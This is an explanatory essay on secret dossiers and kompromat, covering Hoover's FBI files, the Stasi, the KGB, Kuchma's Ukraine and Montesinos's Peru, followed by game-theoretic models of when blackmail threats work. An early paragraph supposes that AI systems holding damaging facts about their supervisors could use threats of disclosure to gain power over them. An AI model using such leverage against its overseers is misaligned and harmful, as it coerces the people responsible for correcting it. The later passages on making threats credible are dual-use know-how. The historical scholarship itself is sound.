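# Secret dossiers and kompromat as instruments of political coercion, from Hoover's FBI to the Stasi

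## What secret dossiers and kompromat are and how they came to light

Kompromat is Russian shorthand for "compromising material", meaning evidence whose disclosure would harm the person it concerns. In the twentieth century, police forces and intelligence services collected such material on politicians, officials, journalists and private citizens, and some used it to make them comply. This happened in democracies as well as dictatorships. The director of the FBI kept folders on presidents and senators in his own office, and East Germany's Ministry for State Security had files on millions of people.

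AI systems now handle people's correspondence and records, and may come to hold damaging facts about the people who supervise them. The history of secret dossiers therefore also bears on whether such a system could gain real power over a person by threatening to disclose those facts, and whether the things that restrained human blackmailers would restrain it.

### The vocabulary

A dossier is a file of what an agency knows about one person, damaging or not. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had one in his office on Adlai Stevenson, the Illinois governor and two-time Democratic presidential nominee. Kompromat is the part of a dossier that could damage its subject. A clear example is a videotape of the Peruvian congressman Alberto Kouri taking $15,000 from Vladimiro Montesinos, the country's intelligence chief.

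Information in a dossier can be damaging even if it is false. The Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975, found that White House staff had asked the FBI for "name checks", or searches of its existing files, on political opponents and critics. The committee thought these searches were especially harmful because nobody did any new work to verify the years-old allegations in the files.

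Scholars use the Russian word *kompromat* in two ways. Choy's *Kompromat* (2020) applies it to a system of government that tolerates crime and blackmails the criminals, whereas Hübert and Little's *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (2021) uses it only for the compromising material itself. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing cases, since an agency can hold a lot of kompromat without running a system of blackmail. Whoever has the material is the holder, and the person it concerns is the target.

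Blackmail is a threat to disclose damaging information unless the target does what the holder demands. Choy quotes a 1999 recording in which Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, orders his security chief to have a tax official tell every collective-farm head that "you could find yourself in jail tomorrow". In a similar order to the interior minister, Kuchma specified that he wanted votes in return. The disclosure here would have gone to a prosecutor, since targets may fear consequences other than publicity. Such a threat is credible if the target believes the holder would carry it out after a refusal.

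Silent leverage is vaguer and probably more common. It is influence that comes from the target knowing or suspecting that a file exists, without any stated demand. According to The New York Review of Books, President Kennedy and his brother feared in 1963 that if they ignored the FBI's warnings about Communists around Martin Luther King, the bureau might pass the charges to the press. That fear could influence them whether or not Hoover asked for anything. Publishers Weekly's *From the Secret Files of J. Edgar Hoover*, a review of papers from Hoover's office, calls his method "indirect blackmail," which means much the same thing.

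Release is disclosure by the holder, to the public or to chosen people such as a spouse, employer or editor. In July 1971, for example, the FBI gave a journalist derogatory information about the lawyer of Daniel Ellsberg, who had passed the Pentagon Papers to the press. It helps to keep the word "leak" for a disclosure that the holder did not choose, as when the Kouri tape got out of Montesinos's office, although the Church Committee described the FBI's disclosure as a leak, as most people would.

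In mutual compromise, each party holds evidence that could ruin the other. Montesinos and a Peruvian judge who signed a receipt for his money were both in this position. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) points out that either side of a corrupt deal can denounce the other.

Hübert and Little's distinction between kompromat on enemies and kompromat on friends applies to all the cases. The holder benefits from publishing material on an enemy, such as a rival candidate, but from withholding material on a subordinate or ally, because that person behaves well to keep it secret.

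### The five cases

Hoover became acting director of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in May 1924 and ran it until his death in May 1972. He kept an Official and Confidential File in his own office, separate from the bureau's central records, where his assistant Helen Gandy watched over it. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) lists folders on many people, including John F. Kennedy, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge and the columnist Joseph Alsop.

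Outsiders gained access to the FBI's secret files in stages. The Nation's *Athan Theoharis Revealed J. Edgar Hoover's Secrets* traces the start to March 1971, when anti-war activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole documents including a routing slip marked COINTELPRO, the name for the FBI's covert programmes, from 1956 to 1971, to disrupt and discredit domestic political groups. A lawsuit by the television reporter Carl Stern forced the release of the founding papers, Congress opened its inquiries in 1975, and Freedom of Information Act requests later led to the release of the office file itself.

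The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, served the ruling party from 1950 until the state fell apart in 1989 and 1990. According to *Aktenlage* (Henke and Engelmann 1995), a German volume on the files as historical evidence, it had 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and 173,000 unofficial collaborators (IM in the German abbreviation), its term for secret informers. It held files on suspected opponents, its own informers and people it merely wanted to vet. In early December 1989, members of the democracy movement occupied its district offices, and a law of 20 December 1991 gave researchers the right to apply for the files.

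Scholars have the least access to the files of the KGB, the Soviet security service from 1954 to 1991. It collected material on Soviet citizens and on foreigners it hoped to recruit, and it inherited habits from Stalin's secret police. Hübert and Little, drawing on the historian Paul Gregory, describe how Stalin kept kompromat on the men he appointed to head that police, covering everything from drinking to the murder of a superior. No crowd occupied the KGB's headquarters and preserved its archive. Henke and Engelmann expected in 1995 that the secret-service archives of the former Soviet Union would stay closed to scholars indefinitely, and they saw the Stasi's papers as the only secure basis for judging how communist security services worked. Historians have since pieced together only parts of the Soviet story.

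In Ukraine, the presidency held the compromising material. Under Kuchma, president from 1994 to 2005, the tax authorities, the interior ministry and the security service gathered evidence of wrongdoing by officeholders and businesspeople. *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (2008) describes monitored graft as both a reward for obedience and a ground for prosecution. The evidence came out through secret recordings of Kuchma's conversations. Human Rights Watch recounts that the Socialist leader Oleksandr Moroz revealed the existence of these recordings in November 2000.

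In Peru, Montesinos held the compromising material. He ran the national intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori during the 1990s. He bribed judges, members of Congress and television owners and had the payments filmed. Peruvians called the tapes vladivideos. McMillan and Zoido write that he also used sexual recordings, some from a brothel where his agents had installed cameras. Someone took the Kouri tape from his office, and an opposition congressman played it to the press on 14 September 2000. Peru's Congress eventually obtained a roomful of the other tapes.

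### Why the evidence is lopsided

Most of these disclosures followed a theft, a betrayal or the fall of a government, so the known cases overrepresent holders who lost control of their material. An agency that kept its archive, its staff and its political protection would hardly appear in the literature. The limited evidence on the Soviet case suggests how much could be missing.

The surviving evidence is also skewed within each case. When blackmail works, the target complies, the holder keeps the file shut, and neither has much reason to record the bargain. Silent leverage involves no bargain to record. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto set up a "dossier cell" to record the crimes of the elite. A later government report found many offences described in the cell's papers but no sign of legal action against anyone. Choy infers that Bhutto kept the evidence secret "presumably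 for use in blackmail". This is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of recorded legal action, and an office that documented scandals but never got round to using them would have left the same papers.

People who keep secret files also destroy them. Hoover had a second office file, the Personal and Confidential File, which Gandy destroyed in the weeks after he died, on orders he had given earlier. She told Congress in 1975 that its contents were strictly personal, but Theoharis and Schipper give good reasons to doubt this. In the autumn of 1971, Hoover had moved eight folders from that file into the one that survives. All eight concern official business, including an attempt by FBI officials to get help from a Supreme Court justice, Abe Fortas, with a case before the Court. By his own record of a meeting with the attorney general, Hoover also said that he kept many of their memoranda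 in the Personal and Confidential File so that clerks wouldn't see them. Any evidence of blackmail may well have been in the destroyed file, though nobody can now show that it was.

Informed people disagree about whether secret files kept Hoover in office. Kessler, in *FBI Director Hoover's Dirty Files*, writes that the files guaranteed him the job for as long as he wanted it. He also reports that Hoover's defenders say he kept sensitive papers in his suite so that young file clerks would not read them. The historian Beverly Gage, quoted in a 2022 Washington Times article that disagrees with her, considers the blackmail explanation "popular legend". She grants that Hoover was skilled at intimidation but argues that nobody lasts 48 years in public office without support from above and below. These positions are closer than they sound, because a director with wide support could still frighten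 the people who did not support him. The length of his tenure cannot show how much support and intimidation each contributed to it.

Refusals reach the public more easily because people who refuse have a story worth telling. Baruch Ivcher owned a Peruvian television channel whose reports on the intelligence service angered the government. The government stripped him of his citizenship, and he lost the channel as a result. He later told an American reporter that six months earlier he had turned down a $19 million bribe. McMillan and Zoido rightly present this as his own account. The punishment was public, but the only evidence they give for the offer is his word, and the story flatters him. Even if it is true, anyone who counted such stories would overestimate how often people refuse.

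People who hold secret material may also exaggerate how much they have. From jail, Montesinos claimed to have more than 30,000 tapes; early reports put the number at about 2,000, and Congress holds a little over 1,600. Some tapes may have vanished with Fujimori, but Montesinos had every reason to let people think there were more. Roger Engelmann, in the volume he edited with Klaus-Dietmar Henke, warns that officials, too, almost always tend to embellish reports on their own work and fit them to what their superiors expect. Bernd Schäfer, another contributor, argued that Stasi officers applied even the label "informer" generously when they registered the Catholic bishops' appointed go-betweens, who met them with the bishops' knowledge. The editors suspect that he underrates how professional those officers were, and in 1995 nobody had made the full comparison of church files that could settle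 the question.

Targets and collaborators also have reasons to distort the truth. Kouri went on television to say that his $15,000 was a personal loan from the secret-police chief. Ulrich Schröter, also writing in Henke and Engelmann, notes that former informers facing disgrace tend to play down their part. They can correctly point out that they never saw or signed what their handlers wrote about them, and he adds that some of the discrepancies come from honest forgetting. People who informed for money or promotion must also be tempted to claim later that the Stasi held compromising material on them.

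### Which evidence to trust

Internal statistics, where they exist, are the best corrective. An agency counting operations for its own managers includes the dull and failed ones along with the successes, so its figures show the total number of operations, which a collection of stories cannot. The Stasi had practical reasons to want accurate information. Its 1979 rules required officers to ask informers how they had obtained each piece of information and whether it was fact or surmise, and inspection groups checked that officers followed them. The counts still depend on the agency's categories, including loose ones such as "informer".

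A holder's own recordings rank next, or equally high. Engelmann places sound recordings above even verbatim transcripts, because a typist can mishear or tidy up what was said. But a recording proves only what the microphone or camera picked up. Montesinos made sure that the camera caught his visitors accepting the cash, so the vladivideos are excellent evidence of who took money but weaker evidence of why. The Kuchma recordings need more care. Wilson (2001), in *Ukraine*, wrote of tapes "supposedly recorded" in the president's office by a disgruntled security officer. His caution was appropriate, since the scandal was only months old. Taken at face value, the passage about the farm heads shows that the president ordered a threat, but not how many farm heads heard it or how many would have delivered the votes anyway.

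Engelmann distinguishes what the existence of a document from the time proves from what the document reports. A handwritten informer's report, signed with a code name that researchers can match to a real person, proves that this person reported to the Stasi in those words, but not that the neighbour quoted in it really made the remark. Hoover's memo on his talk with the attorney general is likewise good evidence of what he was saying about his files while he still had them. Interrogation records can easily mislead, because they often read like transcripts, with the prisoner speaking in the first person. The interrogator composed them, and in the 1950s especially he might have used threats or violence to get the prisoner's signature.

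The least reliable sources are rumour and memoirs written decades later. A famous example is a sexual story about Hoover himself, which the society divorcee Susan Rosenstiel told and the journalist Anthony Summers paid for some thirty years after the supposed event. *Queer Hoover* (Potter, 2006) uses the story to examine how gossip, and perhaps even lies, about sex can help in writing political history. That purpose does not require the story to be true, but the story is much less useful for establishing what Hoover did in 1958.

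## How agencies gathered and filed compromising material

Hoover's FBI got most of its information from people who talked, though it is better known for wiretaps and burglaries. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, counted how often the bureau used each technique in domestic intelligence work. The Church Committee published the count in its exhibits, along with a report by the FBI (1975) on what had become of Hoover's files. The bureau used informants in 83 per cent of cases and confidential police sources in 74 per cent. Agents followed people or approached them under a pretext in 18 per cent, used electronic surveillance in 5 per cent, and broke in or opened mail in 1 per cent. The last figure is probably too low, because the FBI had a special procedure for keeping break-ins out of its records.

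### Acquiring the material

Many informants were volunteers. Between 1940 and 1966, according to The Nation, 100,880 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, regularly reported on their fellow citizens to the FBI's regional offices. They reported first on workers in industrial plants and later on politics in general. The bureau's field offices also passed on what they heard. Marquette University's *FBI Series 16*, a list of the folders in Hoover's office file, includes one for miscellaneous congressional information from the Washington field office, with papers from 1958 to 1965.

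A wiretap gave the FBI everything said on a line, by the target or anyone else. In 1945 the bureau tapped Thomas Corcoran, a Washington lobbyist and former aide to President Roosevelt. The microfilm guide by Theoharis and Schipper lists 1,086 pages from the tap for 8 May to 20 November 1945 alone. The tap continued into 1948, and its records take up most of the first six of the seventeen reels. The FBI sent summaries to the White House, which suggests that the material interested someone, but a file this large has to be read patiently before it can be used against anyone.

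The Stasi relied far more heavily on people. In 1989 it had 91,000 full-time officers, roughly one for every 175 of East Germany's 16 million or so inhabitants. Historians disagree about how many informers these officers ran. Estimates from the 1990s were 173,000 or 174,000. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a figure of 189,000 from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who found that most had informed out of political conviction. He also calculated that 620,000 people had worked undercover for the Stasi at some point in its history. In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued for a total of about 109,000 in 1989. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The Stasi's categories included people who merely lent it a flat for meetings, and historians who exclude them get a smaller number from the same records. These totals don't show how many informers ever supplied anything damaging.

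KGB officers often arranged compromising situations for foreigners in Moscow. They introduced the target to an attractive stranger, steered the pair to a room already fitted with cameras, and took photographs. In 1954 they invited John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy, to dinner at a hotel, got him drunk and photographed him with several men. In February 1957 they caught the American columnist Joseph Alsop in a Moscow hotel room with a man he had just met. Historians know about these operations mainly from targets who confessed and officers who defected, so they know much more about the technique than about how often it failed.

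The Alsop case also shows how one agency's kompromat could end up with another. Alsop described the episode in a statement for the CIA, and the story soon reached Hoover, whose folder on Alsop begins on 27 March 1957.

In Peru, Montesinos had the most elaborate equipment of any of these dossier holders. McMillan and Zoido describe a wall of 25 television screens in his office, showing live pictures from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, the Congress, the courts, central Lima and the airport. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies. The live feeds let him see who was where and with whom. They probably served a different purpose from the brothel and bribery recordings, since an airport camera is unlikely to catch anyone committing an offence.

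### Sorting fact from rumour

The FBI was much better at collecting allegations than at discarding false ones. At the hearing published as the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), the committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, read out an exchange about a civil rights leader in New York. The local office had reported that the man did not sympathise with Communism. Headquarters disagreed, replying that there might be no direct evidence that he was a Communist, but there was also no substantial direct evidence that he was anti-Communist. It told the office to keep investigating. In the months around this exchange, the bureau took three COINTELPRO actions to discredit him.

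Under that standard, a suspicion stood until someone disproved it, and it is nearly impossible to disprove a political sympathy. The FBI watched one religious group for 20 years, hoping to find that it was dangerous, but never did. The Justice Department shared the blame because it had told the bureau to keep collecting information.

Merely asking about a person could start a dossier. Time reports that if President Roosevelt's staff asked for a name check on a critic and the FBI had nothing on that person, the bureau opened a file.

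Much of what agents recorded was accurate but useless. In May 1970 the Baltimore office reported on a local women's liberation group. The agent wrote that the women had begun meeting in the summer of 1968, gathered in one another's homes, had no officers, and had decided to collect pledges of a dollar from those who could afford it. He also noted their wish to escape the "humdrum existence" of being only wives and mothers. Copies went to Navy and Army intelligence, and Schwarz told the senators that the bureau had decided to continue investigating.

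The Stasi had better rules, on paper, for separating fact from surmise. Montesinos was stricter still, at least about the evidence that mattered most to him. When people signed receipts or contracts for his money, he secretly had their signatures compared with those on their national identity cards. He never found a false one. Unlike an FBI official who filed a rumour "for information", he had a practical reason to check, because he expected to need these documents if someone turned against him, and a forged signature would have made a receipt worthless.

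### Indexing and finding it again

Every agency needed its officers to be able to find material in its files quickly, but each additional person with access was another who might leak it.

The Stasi dealt with this by splitting its index in two. One set of cards, form F16, was filed by real name. Each card gave the person's date of birth, other personal details and a registration number, but no cover name, and it did not show whether the person was an informer or a suspect. The second set, form F22, was filed by registration number and gave the type of case, the cover name and the unit responsible, but not the real name. A clerk who saw a single card therefore learned very little. An officer who wanted to know what the Stasi had on a neighbour had to use the name to find the number, then the number to find the case, and only then could he find the file. The files eventually took up about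 111 kilometres of shelving and would have been almost unusable without the two indexes.

Hoover kept the most sensitive papers out of the FBI's central index. Francis Biddle, attorney general in the 1940s, spoke of 10 million personal files in the central system. Congress could subpoena these files, and senior officials at the Justice Department or the White House could ask to see them. A paper with no entry in the index did not officially exist, as Theoharis points out in his introduction to the guide, and Hoover could destroy it without leaving a gap.

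The Official and Confidential file is the largest surviving part of this arrangement, with 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. In an October 1941 memo, Hoover described its contents as "various and sundry items believed inadvisable to be included in the general files". Its only index was by name and subject, with cross references. The file held gossip about politicians, policy papers on wiretapping, and a good deal of material that would have embarrassed only Hoover. It includes folders from 1943 and 1944 on rumours that he was homosexual, and one from 1971 about a female employee who wore a wig.

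The Personal and Confidential file was even more restricted, which complicated the bureau's own searches. When Hoover asked for a summary on Senator George McGovern in 1971, officials had to go through the central records and then assure him that they had also checked "the personal records in the Director's Office". Few people could have made that second search, so keeping a fact in those drawers protected it from subpoena but also hid it from nearly everyone who might have used it.

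Memos labelled "Do Not File" were supposed to leave no permanent trace. According to Tiernan's summary of a House hearing on 1 December 1975, John McDermott, then the assistant director in charge of records, gave an innocent explanation for the label. Officials typed memos of lasting value on white paper and temporary ones on blue, he said, and "Do Not File" marked a purely informative memo that the recipient returned to its author for filing or destruction. McDermott said the aim was to cut down on paper, but he conceded that the label could help someone cover something up.

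The FBI had a separate procedure for recording break-ins. A field office asked headquarters for permission, and Hoover or his deputy, Clyde Tolson, gave it in an unnumbered memo that stayed out of the central files. The field office kept its own note in a safe until inspectors had seen it, then destroyed it. Historians know about this because Hoover kept a July 1966 memo in which an official described the procedure and called the break-ins "clearly illegal".

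From 1949, according to Marquette University's *FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) Records*, agents put the caption "JUNE" on reports of anything they learned from taps, bugs, break-ins or opened mail, or from sensitive sources such as high officials and their secretaries. These reports went to a separate Special File Room at headquarters. The caption hid the source from ordinary users of the files.

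The FBI's Sex Deviates file had its own card index of people accused of homosexuality, and from 1951 the bureau used the file to pass allegations about public employees to their employers. The file grew to more than 300,000 pages, so The Nation's description of it as buried under the "Do Not File" label is misleading if it suggests a few hidden memos. The separate index kept the subject away from clerks who had no need to see it, but it also made it easy to look up a name and find an accusation. The FBI destroyed the file in the late 1970s with the approval of the National Archives, so nobody can measure how much of it was true.

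Hoover sometimes hid a programme just by renaming it. His list of people to detain in an emergency was called the Custodial Detention Index in 1939, the Security Index from 1943 and the Administrative Index from 1971. If an attorney general asked about the list by an old name, Hoover could answer that no such programme existed.

Montesinos seems to have had no comparable index. The tapes that McMillan and Zoido cite have numbers and labels such as "Meeting Dr.-Crousillat-Gisela", but some recordings have neither a title nor a date. Without a reliable inventory, the size of the collection is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure* put it at 2,400 videos or more, while Congress has about 1,600.

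### A rumour about Adlai Stevenson

One of Hoover's secret files began with a remark made to a New York detective in the spring of 1952. The detective was investigating fixed basketball games involving players from Bradley University in Peoria, Illinois. Some of the players told him that David Owen, the university's president, and Adlai Stevenson, the governor of Illinois, were homosexual, an allegation that could end a career at the time. They were reporting the men's reputations and did not claim to have witnessed anything.

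The detective told the FBI's New York office, which told headquarters. Officials there wrote it up in a memo and put Stevenson's name on a card in the Sex Deviates index. The memo went into a folder in Hoover's office. The folder's earliest papers date from 3 April 1952, a few months before Stevenson won the Democratic nomination for president. After he lost the election in November, the FBI started two more folders, one on Bradley University and one on Owen.

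The papers Theoharis later published from the Stevenson folder contain no proof of the story. The story was recorded in a more official form at each step, but without any new evidence. Someone who saw only the index card would have found a governor's name in a list of "sex deviates", with no hint that the source was a group of students in trouble with the law. The bureau kept the story even when it failed to confirm it. The Owen folder has papers from as late as April 1970.

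### What happened to the files in 1972

On 2 May 1972, the day Hoover died, acting attorney general Richard Kleindienst ordered that Hoover's offices be secured. Kleindienst remembered meaning the whole suite, but John Mohr, the FBI's head of administration, locked only Hoover's personal office, which was all he remembered being told to lock. The files were elsewhere in the suite with Helen Gandy, so the misunderstanding, if it was one, left them in her possession.

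Helen Gandy, Hoover's secretary, turned over the Official and Confidential file to Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, on 4 May 1972. When inspectors compared it in January 1975 with a list from October 1971, three folders were missing, all under the names of present or former FBI officials. The FBI inquiry could not account for them and guessed that they had held copies of personnel papers. Theoharis gives a more mundane explanation, that Hoover had earlier ordered their contents moved to the central files and Gandy had forgotten to destroy the index cards. Another folder, on the former Treasury official Harry Dexter White, had gone by then because Hoover had authorised its destruction in October 1966.

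The Personal and Confidential file was among the papers taken to Hoover's house. Movers packed about 35 drawers of what Gandy called personal correspondence into cardboard boxes and took them there. She spent about two months reading through the papers. Between mid-May and mid-July, FBI staff collected the boxes in batches and destroyed the contents. Time's *FBI* reports her testimony that she had everything burned or shredded.

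Raymond Smith, a truck driver, told the inquiry that he had delivered 20 to 25 full filing cabinets to the house, and that a drawer had slid open to show light-coloured folders about an inch thick. Inspectors interviewed nearly 40 people who had helped to move things, and none remembered such a delivery. Hoover's former chauffeur, James Crawford, said in interview notes taken by the FBI (1975) that 20 cabinets would almost have filled the basement room and that he had only ever seen six. The inspectors decided that Smith was honest but confused. By October, Smith was telling Senate staff that there had been 15 or more cabinets and that he could not remember exactly, according to a statement in other FBI papers (1975).

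Smith was probably wrong about the number, even though the bureau was investigating itself. The error matters less than it seems, because nobody disputes that 35 drawers of paper went to the house and that the FBI destroyed what was in them. That many drawers could easily have held a secret file. The main weakness in the official account is that it relies on the word of Gandy and her assistant, Erma Metcalf, that they found nothing official there.

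Both women also told the inquiry that people hardly ever consulted the surviving file, which Metcalf called "very inactive". This is plausible, though they had an obvious interest in making the file sound harmless. A file could also worry the person named on it even if nobody had opened it for years.

### The people who knew

The secrecy depended on many ordinary employees. Special agents drove to Hoover's house and carried sealed boxes out of the basement, and they said they didn't know what was inside. Clerks took the boxes from them at a loading dock. Felt had collected about two cabinets of files from the assistant directors' offices a few months before Hoover died, and he admitted that there was one drawer he had never examined. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, talked freely in a recorded interview about the derogatory material in the office file.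 The House subcommittee played the recording during Gandy's testimony, and she disputed much of it.

Roberto Huamán Azcurra, the Peruvian intelligence service's head of electronic information, told the Congreso de la República (2003) in a prison interview that his staff recorded political programmes on television and radio, transcribed them word for word and sent the transcripts upstairs for others to analyse. He denied that his department had ever tapped a telephone, though it was in his interest to deny it. He also complained that Montesinos bypassed officers and gave orders directly to their subordinates. One of them, Tolentino, had filmed a birthday party for Montesinos's daughter without the knowledge of Huamán, who was supposedly his superior.

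Montesinos bypassed the chain of command, so fewer managers knew what he was recording. But the cameramen still knew, as did his bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, who later described how much money came in each month and what some of the politicians had received.

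## When a threat of exposure produces compliance

Compromising material gets its holder nothing unless the target would rather obey than risk exposure. That choice depends on four quantities. Let L be the target's loss from exposure, and D the target's loss from doing what the holder demands. Let r be the chance that the material comes out if the target refuses, and s the chance that it comes out even if the target obeys. Both r and s include the chance of a leak, since a leak hurts the target as much as a release by the holder.

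Refusing costs the target r × L on average. Obeying costs D, plus s × L because the danger has not gone away. The target does better to obey when D + sL is less than rL, or

D < (r − s) × L

The holder's leverage depends on the gap between r, the probability of exposure if the target refuses, and s, the probability if the target complies. If the holder were certain to publish either way, both would be 1, and the target would have no reason to obey, however ruinous the secret. This makes it hard to blackmail an enemy. A party leader with a rival's secret wants to publish it anyway, so the rival may put r at 0.9 and s at 0.8, and will give up very little to reduce the risk by 0.1.

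In an invented case, a deputy minister has a secret whose exposure would mean a loss of 100 to her, on a scale where an even chance of losing 100 is as bad for her as a certain loss of 50. She thinks the chance of exposure is 0.6 if she refuses a demand (r) and 0.2 if she obeys (s), so the largest loss she would accept to obey is 0.4 × 100, or 40. The holder asks her to drop an inquiry, which would mean a loss of 15. Her expected loss is 35 if she obeys (15 plus 0.2 × 100) and 60 if she refuses, so she drops the inquiry.

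Suppose she expects three such demands. Obeying all of them would mean a loss of 45, which is over the limit, so she refuses the first. The holder therefore has a reason to hide how many demands are coming. If she believes each time that the demand is the last, she compares a loss of 35 from obeying with 60 from refusing, and obeys. After three rounds her total loss is 65, more than if she had refused at the start. Obeying can also make the secret more damaging, because dropping an inquiry under pressure is itself a scandal. If that raises her loss from exposure to 150, the limit for the next demand rises to 60.

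For a single demand of 15, the target only has to decide whether r is above 0.35, the point where she expects to lose as much by obeying as by refusing. The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this kind of break-even probability the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He was asking how sure the Soviet Union would have to be of an American nuclear attack before it preferred to strike first, but a blackmail target's choice has the same form. Her decision depends on her own estimate of r, so the holder can raise it with a hint or a rumour as well as with real intent. Under silent leverage she also has to guess D, because nobody has told her what the holder wants.

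### Why a holder would carry out the threat

Once a target has refused, releasing the material will not bring obedience. It also uses up the holder's leverage and invites retaliation from someone with little left to lose. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that someone who makes this kind of threat never gains by fulfilling it. A target who understands this will consider release unlikely and set r low. The holder can still benefit from committing himself in advance to release, because a threat that works does not have to be fulfilled.

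Ellsberg took up the same difficulty in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959. In his version, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. He listed four ways to make a punishment believable when it would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational, which he thought Hitler did without pretending.

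For an agency with many files, the natural forfeit for not carrying out a threat is its reputation. Suppose the deputy minister's blackmailer would lose 50 through retaliation and lost future demands if he released her secret. Twenty other officials have similar secrets, but each puts r at 0.3, just too low to make them agree to a demand of 15. If her disgrace persuades them all that r is 0.6, and each concession is worth 15 to him, he gains 300, more than the 50 he loses. With only two other officials he would gain 30, less than he would lose, so he would do better to keep quiet. Schelling's own example is that a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to think of its reputation in later accidents.

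Blackmailers can build a reputation for carrying out threats only if other targets learn of them, though, and they usually make their demands in secret. Newspaper readers cannot tell whether an official's disgrace was a punishment or an ordinary scandal. Other targets can tell only if they know that someone made a demand and that the official refused it. President Kuchma's order about the collective-farm heads would have met this condition, since all of them were to receive the same message. If one had gone to jail after his district voted the wrong way, the rest could have guessed that he was being punished for the vote.

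Schelling also argued that a threat should leave as little room for judgment as possible. If the holder asks only for "loyalty", both sides can agree afterwards that the target was loyal enough, and the target can anticipate this. A threat tied to a particular vote on a particular day is more credible, but it also gives the target something definite to report to the police. Silent leverage leaves little evidence of a crime, but the target can always find a reason to think that he has done nothing to trigger exposure.

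### Small releases

Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few with little harm to himself and teach the target to expect the rest. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) analyzed the effect of this in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. In their model, an aggressor demands regular payments from a weaker party, and neither side can make binding commitments. If the aggressor's only punishment is a total one that would hurt both of them, the victim pays nothing because she knows he will not use it.

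The result changes if the aggressor can take a visible step that has only a small chance of causing the disaster. Suppose that a blackmailer would lose 50 from full exposure, and that the target's continuing payments are worth 10 to him. Exposing everything would leave him worse off. A public hint with a 10 per cent chance of bringing everything out carries an average loss of 5 and preserves payments worth 9 on average, so he would be willing to drop one if the target refused to pay. He also has to, because a target who gets away with one refusal will stop paying for good. Schwarz and Sonin proved that an aggressor in this position can extract nearly as much as the victim would lose in the disaster.

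Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London under Louis XV. He quarrelled with his ambassador, and his superiors told him to resign and come home. D'Eon had a copy of secret letters about French preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay. At first the court was reluctant to give him anything, since publishing the letters would have made him a hated traitor in both countries. He then published a pamphlet with a few short extracts and vague hints about the rest. Each hint might have prompted the English to steal the papers, so he was visibly risking full disclosure. France let him stay and paid him an allowance. The case shows that the tactic can work, but not how often it fails, because Schwarz and Sonin picked it to illustrate their model.

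Even in the model, compliance is not guaranteed, because there is another equilibrium in which the victim pays nothing and the aggressor does nothing. Which equilibrium they reach depends only on the two sides' expectations. The model also requires that the aggressor be able to repeat the harm without limit. If the target knows that the holder has only ten damaging documents, the threat to release the tenth is all-or-nothing, and she can ignore it. The holder then has no future payments to protect by releasing the ninth, so she can ignore that threat too, and so on back to the first. Real targets seldom know how many documents there are, which gives a holder a good reason to exaggerate. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, studied repeated bargaining between players with private information and concluded that brinkmanship is likely to fail in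 that setting.

### Why the holder cannot promise to stop

The deputy minister would concede more if she had a guarantee that the first demand was the last. The holder would like to offer her one, but he cannot make it binding. Courts enforce ordinary contracts, and Schelling remarks that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets others safely lend the company money. But no court will enforce a blackmailer's promise. Even if he handed over the file, she could not be sure that he had kept no copy.

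In Schelling's best-known example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise credible. One extreme solution is for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can ruin him if he talks. Compromising material can therefore secure the target's promise, but it doesn't secure the holder's promise unless the target has something equally damaging on the holder.

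Schwarz and Sonin explain that a single large payment is a poor way to buy safety because the aggressor, once paid, is as free to attack as before. Regular payments work better because he would lose the remaining ones if he attacked. A continuing arrangement can therefore lower s, the chance that a blackmail target is exposed despite obeying, but only if the target accepts that the demands will continue. A legislator who is useful at every vote may be fairly safe from exposure while he remains in parliament. When he retires, whoever holds the material has less to lose by exposing him.

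### Kompromat that keeps subordinates honest

Many targets work for the person who holds the kompromat and could have declined the job. Hübert and Little modeled this situation with a leader and a secret-police chief. The chief privately learns whether a group is dangerous and reports to the leader, who decides how harshly to treat the group. The chief wants harsher treatment than the leader does, so he is tempted to report a danger that does not exist. Afterwards the leader finds out what the chief knew and can release kompromat on him if he lied. Even if he told the truth, the kompromat leaks with probability ν.

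Let b be the chief's bias, meaning how much harsher he wants the policy to be than the leader does, and let C be the difference that his information makes to the leader's estimate of the danger. If b is no more than C/2, the chief tells the truth without any threat, because a lie would push the policy too far even for him. If b is larger, he gains 2C(b − C/2) by lying. Suppose he loses κ if the kompromat is released, which is certain after a lie and has probability ν after the truth. Lying then adds (1 − ν)κ to his expected loss, and the kompromat deters him if this is at least 2C(b − C/2). This is the target's choice from before, with r = 1 and s = ν.

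The chief also has to accept the job, and the leader has to compensate him for the risk of a leak. Let G be the difference between what an honest replacement would cost the leader and what the chief could earn elsewhere. Hübert and Little's main condition is then

2C(b − C/2) / (1 − ν) ≤ κ ≤ G / ν

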